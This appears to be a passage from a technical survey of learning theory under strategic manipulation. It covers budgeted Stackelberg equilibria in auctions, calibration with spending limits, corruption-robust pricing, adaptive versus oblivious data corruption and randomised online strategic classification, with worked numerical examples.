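Fikioris and colleagues call the best plan of this kind a budgeted Stackelberg equilibrium. The learner best-responds within each phase, and the manipulator has to meet its limit only on average over the phases. With one limit, two phases are always enough. Each mixed strategy, with the learner's response to it, can be plotted as a point showing the manipulator's spending and payoff. By dividing its time between two strategies, the manipulator can reach any point on the line segment between them, and it never needs more than two strategies to get the highest payoff for a given spending. With k limits, the manipulator may need k + 1 phases, and with none it needs only one.

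In their auctions, the learner bids λ times an item's value and adjusts λ after each auction:

new λ = λ + η(ρ − payment)

Here ρ is the average amount it can spend per auction and η is a small step size. Suppose both players' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each can spend 1 per auction, and the winner pays the other's bid. If each responds only to the other's current bids, both settle at λ = 6 and win items worth an average of 0.333 per auction. A manipulator who anticipates the learner's adjustment bids more on items of little value to it and wins a third of the items it considers worthless. This raises the price of the items the learner wins, so the learner's λ falls to 4.82. The average value won per auction rises to 0.359 for the manipulator and falls to 0.293 for the learner.

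The manipulator can't do much better than the budgeted Stackelberg value by exploiting the rule's predictability. Fikioris and colleagues prove that its total exceeds this value by at most a term of order T^(2/3) if η is of order T^(−2/3). Their general theorem requires that the learner's nonzero values are never tiny compared with the manipulator's. They also construct cases without this condition where the excess is almost proportional to T.

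### Why calibration no longer does both jobs

In games without spending limits, a learner can keep its swap regret low by forecasting the manipulator's next move and responding to the forecast. The forecasts need to be calibrated, meaning that the manipulator's average play over the rounds with a given forecast matches that forecast. The learner then learns well and resists manipulation.

A learner with a spending limit cannot have low regret against every sequence. Suppose it can afford to buy in half of T rounds. Items are worth 0.5 in the first half of the game, and afterwards they are all worth 1 or all worth nothing. The learner must decide how much to spend in the first half without knowing which will happen. Its largest possible loss is smallest if it spends three quarters of its money in that half. Even then, it earns T/16 less in either case than the best fixed rate of buying would,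 so its regret grows in proportion to T.

In *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026) therefore set two weaker goals. First, the manipulator should earn at most its budgeted Stackelberg value, plus a vanishing amount per round. Second, whenever the manipulator keeps to a fixed mixed strategy for a while, the learner should do about as well as the best response within its budget. Calibration conditioned on the learner's own responses achieves the first goal but not the second.

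For example, the learner can either spend 0.5 per round or do nothing, which costs and earns nothing. The manipulator chooses state 1 or state 2 by tossing a fair coin.

| Action | Payoff and cost in state 1 | Payoff and cost in state 2 | Average payoff and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.45, 0.5 | 0.45, 0.5 | 0.45, 0.5 |
| Bold | 0.40, 0 | 0.80, 1 | 0.60, 0.5 |

Suppose the learner forecasts state 1 with certainty in half the rounds and state 2 with certainty in the other half, regardless of the truth. When it expects state 1, it chooses the cautious action because the payoff is higher. When it expects state 2, it is allowed the bold action only half the time, which would earn 0.40, so it is cautious again. The learner is therefore cautious in every round, and over those rounds its forecasts average to a probability of one half for each state, which is correct. Its response-based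 calibration error is zero and the manipulator can't exploit it. Yet it loses 0.15 per round, because it never finds out that the bold action is allowed on average.

Fikioris and colleagues' second paper addresses this by also tracking a weighted error, in which each mistake about cost is multiplied by the value of an extra unit of money under the forecast. In the example, the forecast of state 2 overstates the bold action's average cost by 0.5 when money is worth at least 0.7 per unit. The forecast of state 1 understates it by 0.5 when money is worth at most 0.1. The weighted errors don't cancel, so an algorithm that keeps them small can't go on making these forecasts. When both kinds of error are kept small, the manipulator's excess over its budgeted Stackelberg value is of order √T. The learner's regret in each phase is also of order √T if the manipulator uses a fixed number of phases.

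This pair of strategies isn't always a Nash equilibrium. Under the benchmark, the learner spends at the same average rate in every phase, but a learner who knew the second phase would be more rewarding could gain by saving money for it. If the manipulator uses a single phase, the learner does best by spending evenly, and the pair is an approximate equilibrium except where ties between the learner's responses matter.

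### An unknown number of false answers

A corruption budget C limits the number of rounds in which the manipulator can falsify the learner's data. The learner loses much more if it doesn't know C. Suppose a seller posts a price in each of a million rounds, and every buyer values the item at the same unknown v between 0 and 1. The seller sees only whether the buyer accepts, and the manipulator can reverse up to C of these answers. The seller's loss in each round is v minus its revenue.

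If the seller knows that C is 10, it can search for v by repeatedly halving the possible range, trying each price 21 times. At least 11 of the 21 answers are true, so the majority is always right. Twenty prices narrow v down to within about a millionth, and the total loss is at most about 421.

If the seller doesn't know C, it faces a trade-off:

1. Suppose that its algorithm loses at most R in total when v = 0.5 and all answers are true. Any price above 0.5 fails to sell and loses 0.5, so it posts such prices at most 2R times.
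2. Now let v be 1, and let the manipulator report a refusal whenever the price is above 0.5. A seller whose algorithm is deterministic sees the same answers as before and posts the same prices.
3. The manipulator needs at most 2R false answers, while the seller loses at least 0.5 in all the other rounds.

A seller who searches without repeating any price loses at most about 21 when every answer is true, but the manipulator can make that seller lose almost 500,000 with at most 42 false answers. To be safe from this attack at a given C, the seller has to accept a possible loss of more than C/2 even when every answer is true.

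Zuo (2023) proves a lower bound of this kind for an unknown C in *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search*, where the value varies smoothly with a buyer's features. With one feature, Zuo's pricing algorithm has a loss of order √T + C√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, without knowing C. This fits the trade-off, since this upper bound reaches order T when C is about √T, the loss on clean data. If the learner only has to guess v, and its loss is the distance between the guess and v, the loss falls to order C log T. The learner can keep checking guesses slightly above its current estimate because each adds little loss, whereas a seller who tests a higher price may lose the whole sale.

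### Manipulators who see the sample

A limit on corrupted records also does not specify what the manipulator knows when it corrupts them. Huber's manipulator is oblivious, meaning that it must choose a distribution in advance, while the stronger, adaptive manipulator sees the sample first.

Suppose a learner has 100 precise measurements and discards every value that appears more than once, because it takes repeats as a sign of tampering. An oblivious manipulator can't predict the genuine values, so if it plants repeats, the learner discards only those. An adaptive manipulator who controls five more records can copy the five largest measurements, which makes the learner discard the originals too.

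The learner can remove this advantage by collecting more data than it needs. If it gathers 10,000 measurements, the manipulator plants 500 copies, and the learner keeps a random 1% of all the records, the expected number of copies that survive together with their originals is about 0.05. The other surviving copies look like draws from a distribution that an oblivious manipulator could have chosen.

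*On the Power of Adaptivity in Statistical Adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) proves this kind of equivalence for every algorithm when the manipulator can only add records. For other kinds of corruption, it proves the equivalence for algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages. Random subsampling works less well when one record can hold a lot of information, because an adaptive manipulator could write details of the whole sample into each record it plants. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) shows that some classes of distributions can be learned when an oblivious manipulator adds records but not when an adaptive one does.

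All these results about corruption are worst-case guarantees, which limit the learner's loss whatever the manipulator does and whatever its aim. The learner's algorithm is an equilibrium strategy if it has the lowest possible worst-case loss, the manipulator gains exactly what the learner loses, and the minimax theorem applies. The manipulator's equilibrium strategy is then a least favourable distribution over corruptions, as in Huber's game. If the learner doesn't know C, the players aren't in a single game with one value, and defining an equilibrium requires the learner's beliefs about how likely each C is.

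### What a learner gains by randomising

A learner with a predictable algorithm can lose every round. In matching pennies, each player picks heads or tails, and the manipulator earns 1 if the picks differ. Fikioris and colleagues point out that the manipulator can simulate a deterministic learner and earn 1 every round, twice its Stackelberg value of 1/2.

*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) measures the gain from randomising when applicants arrive one at a time. The applicants behave as in the one-shot version, except that each can switch to at most Δ other profiles. An adversary who knows the learner's probabilities picks the next applicant. The learner then draws a classifier and shows it to the applicant, who responds. Afterwards the learner sees the displayed profile and the true label, but not the original profile.

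Suppose applicants with a central profile can switch to any of 100 others, and applicants with any of those 100 can switch only to the central one. The correct rule accepts exactly one of the 100 profiles, and the learner has to find it. Central applicants are qualified because they can switch to the accepted profile, and applicants who start with any of the other 99 aren't.

- A deterministic learner may make 99 mistakes. If it accepts a profile, the adversary sends an unqualified applicant who has it, and the learner rules out one profile. If it accepts nobody, the adversary sends a central applicant.
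- A learner who accepts one remaining profile at random never rejects a central applicant, who sees the rule and switches. When k profiles remain, an unqualified applicant with one of them gets in with probability 1/k, and the learner rules out that profile either way. Its expected number of mistakes is at most 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2.

The learner benefits here from revealing its draw. If the draw were secret, a central applicant would have to guess which profile the learner accepted and would usually fail. In the attribute game, secrecy protected the learner because the manipulator used any knowledge of the draw only to do harm. Hutton and colleagues note that with a secret draw, regret may grow in proportion to T.

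Randomising doesn't help this much in every problem. Let d be the Littlestone dimension of the learner's set of classifiers, the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when nobody manipulates. If some classifier in the set makes no mistakes, Hutton and colleagues prove that in the worst case any learner makes at least on the order of

min(√(Td), dΔ)

mistakes, while the known bound for deterministic learners is of order dΔ in long games. With d = 5 and Δ = 100, and ignoring constants, the lower bound is 71 after 1,000 applicants. It reaches the deterministic figure of 500 at 50,000 applicants, so beyond that point randomising can't improve the order of the bound. For shorter games, they give a randomised algorithm whose expected mistakes are of order √(Td log Δ).

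Their algorithm for n classifiers shows where the √T comes from. With probability p, the learner accepts everyone, so nobody has a reason to switch profiles and the learner sees the true one. Otherwise, it uses a random classifier from those not yet ruled out.

1. Accepting everyone causes at most pT mistakes on average.
2. If a share δ of the remaining classifiers would be wrong about an applicant, a random one is wrong with probability δ.
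3. An accept-everyone round would remove that share, so the logarithm of the number remaining falls by at least pδ on average.
4. This logarithm starts at log n and can't go below zero, so the δ's add up to at most (log n)/p on average.

The average total number of mistakes is at most pT + (log n)/p. This bound is smallest at p = √((log n)/T), where it equals 2√(T log n). With 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 applicants, the learner accepts everyone about 2.6% of the time and makes at most about 526 mistakes on average. Trying one classifier until it fails, then the next, could lead to 999 mistakes.

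If every classifier makes some mistakes, the learner's regret compares it with the best single classifier, judged by how applicants would have responded to that classifier. Hutton and colleagues reduce the bound on this regret from order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, to √(T log n), the same as without manipulation. To achieve this, the learner has to use rules from outside its own set. One that keeps to its n classifiers has a worst-case regret of at least order

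min(√(T log n) + n, √(Tn log n)).

With the same 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 applicants, and again ignoring constants, this is about 1,263, compared with 263 for a learner that can use any rule.
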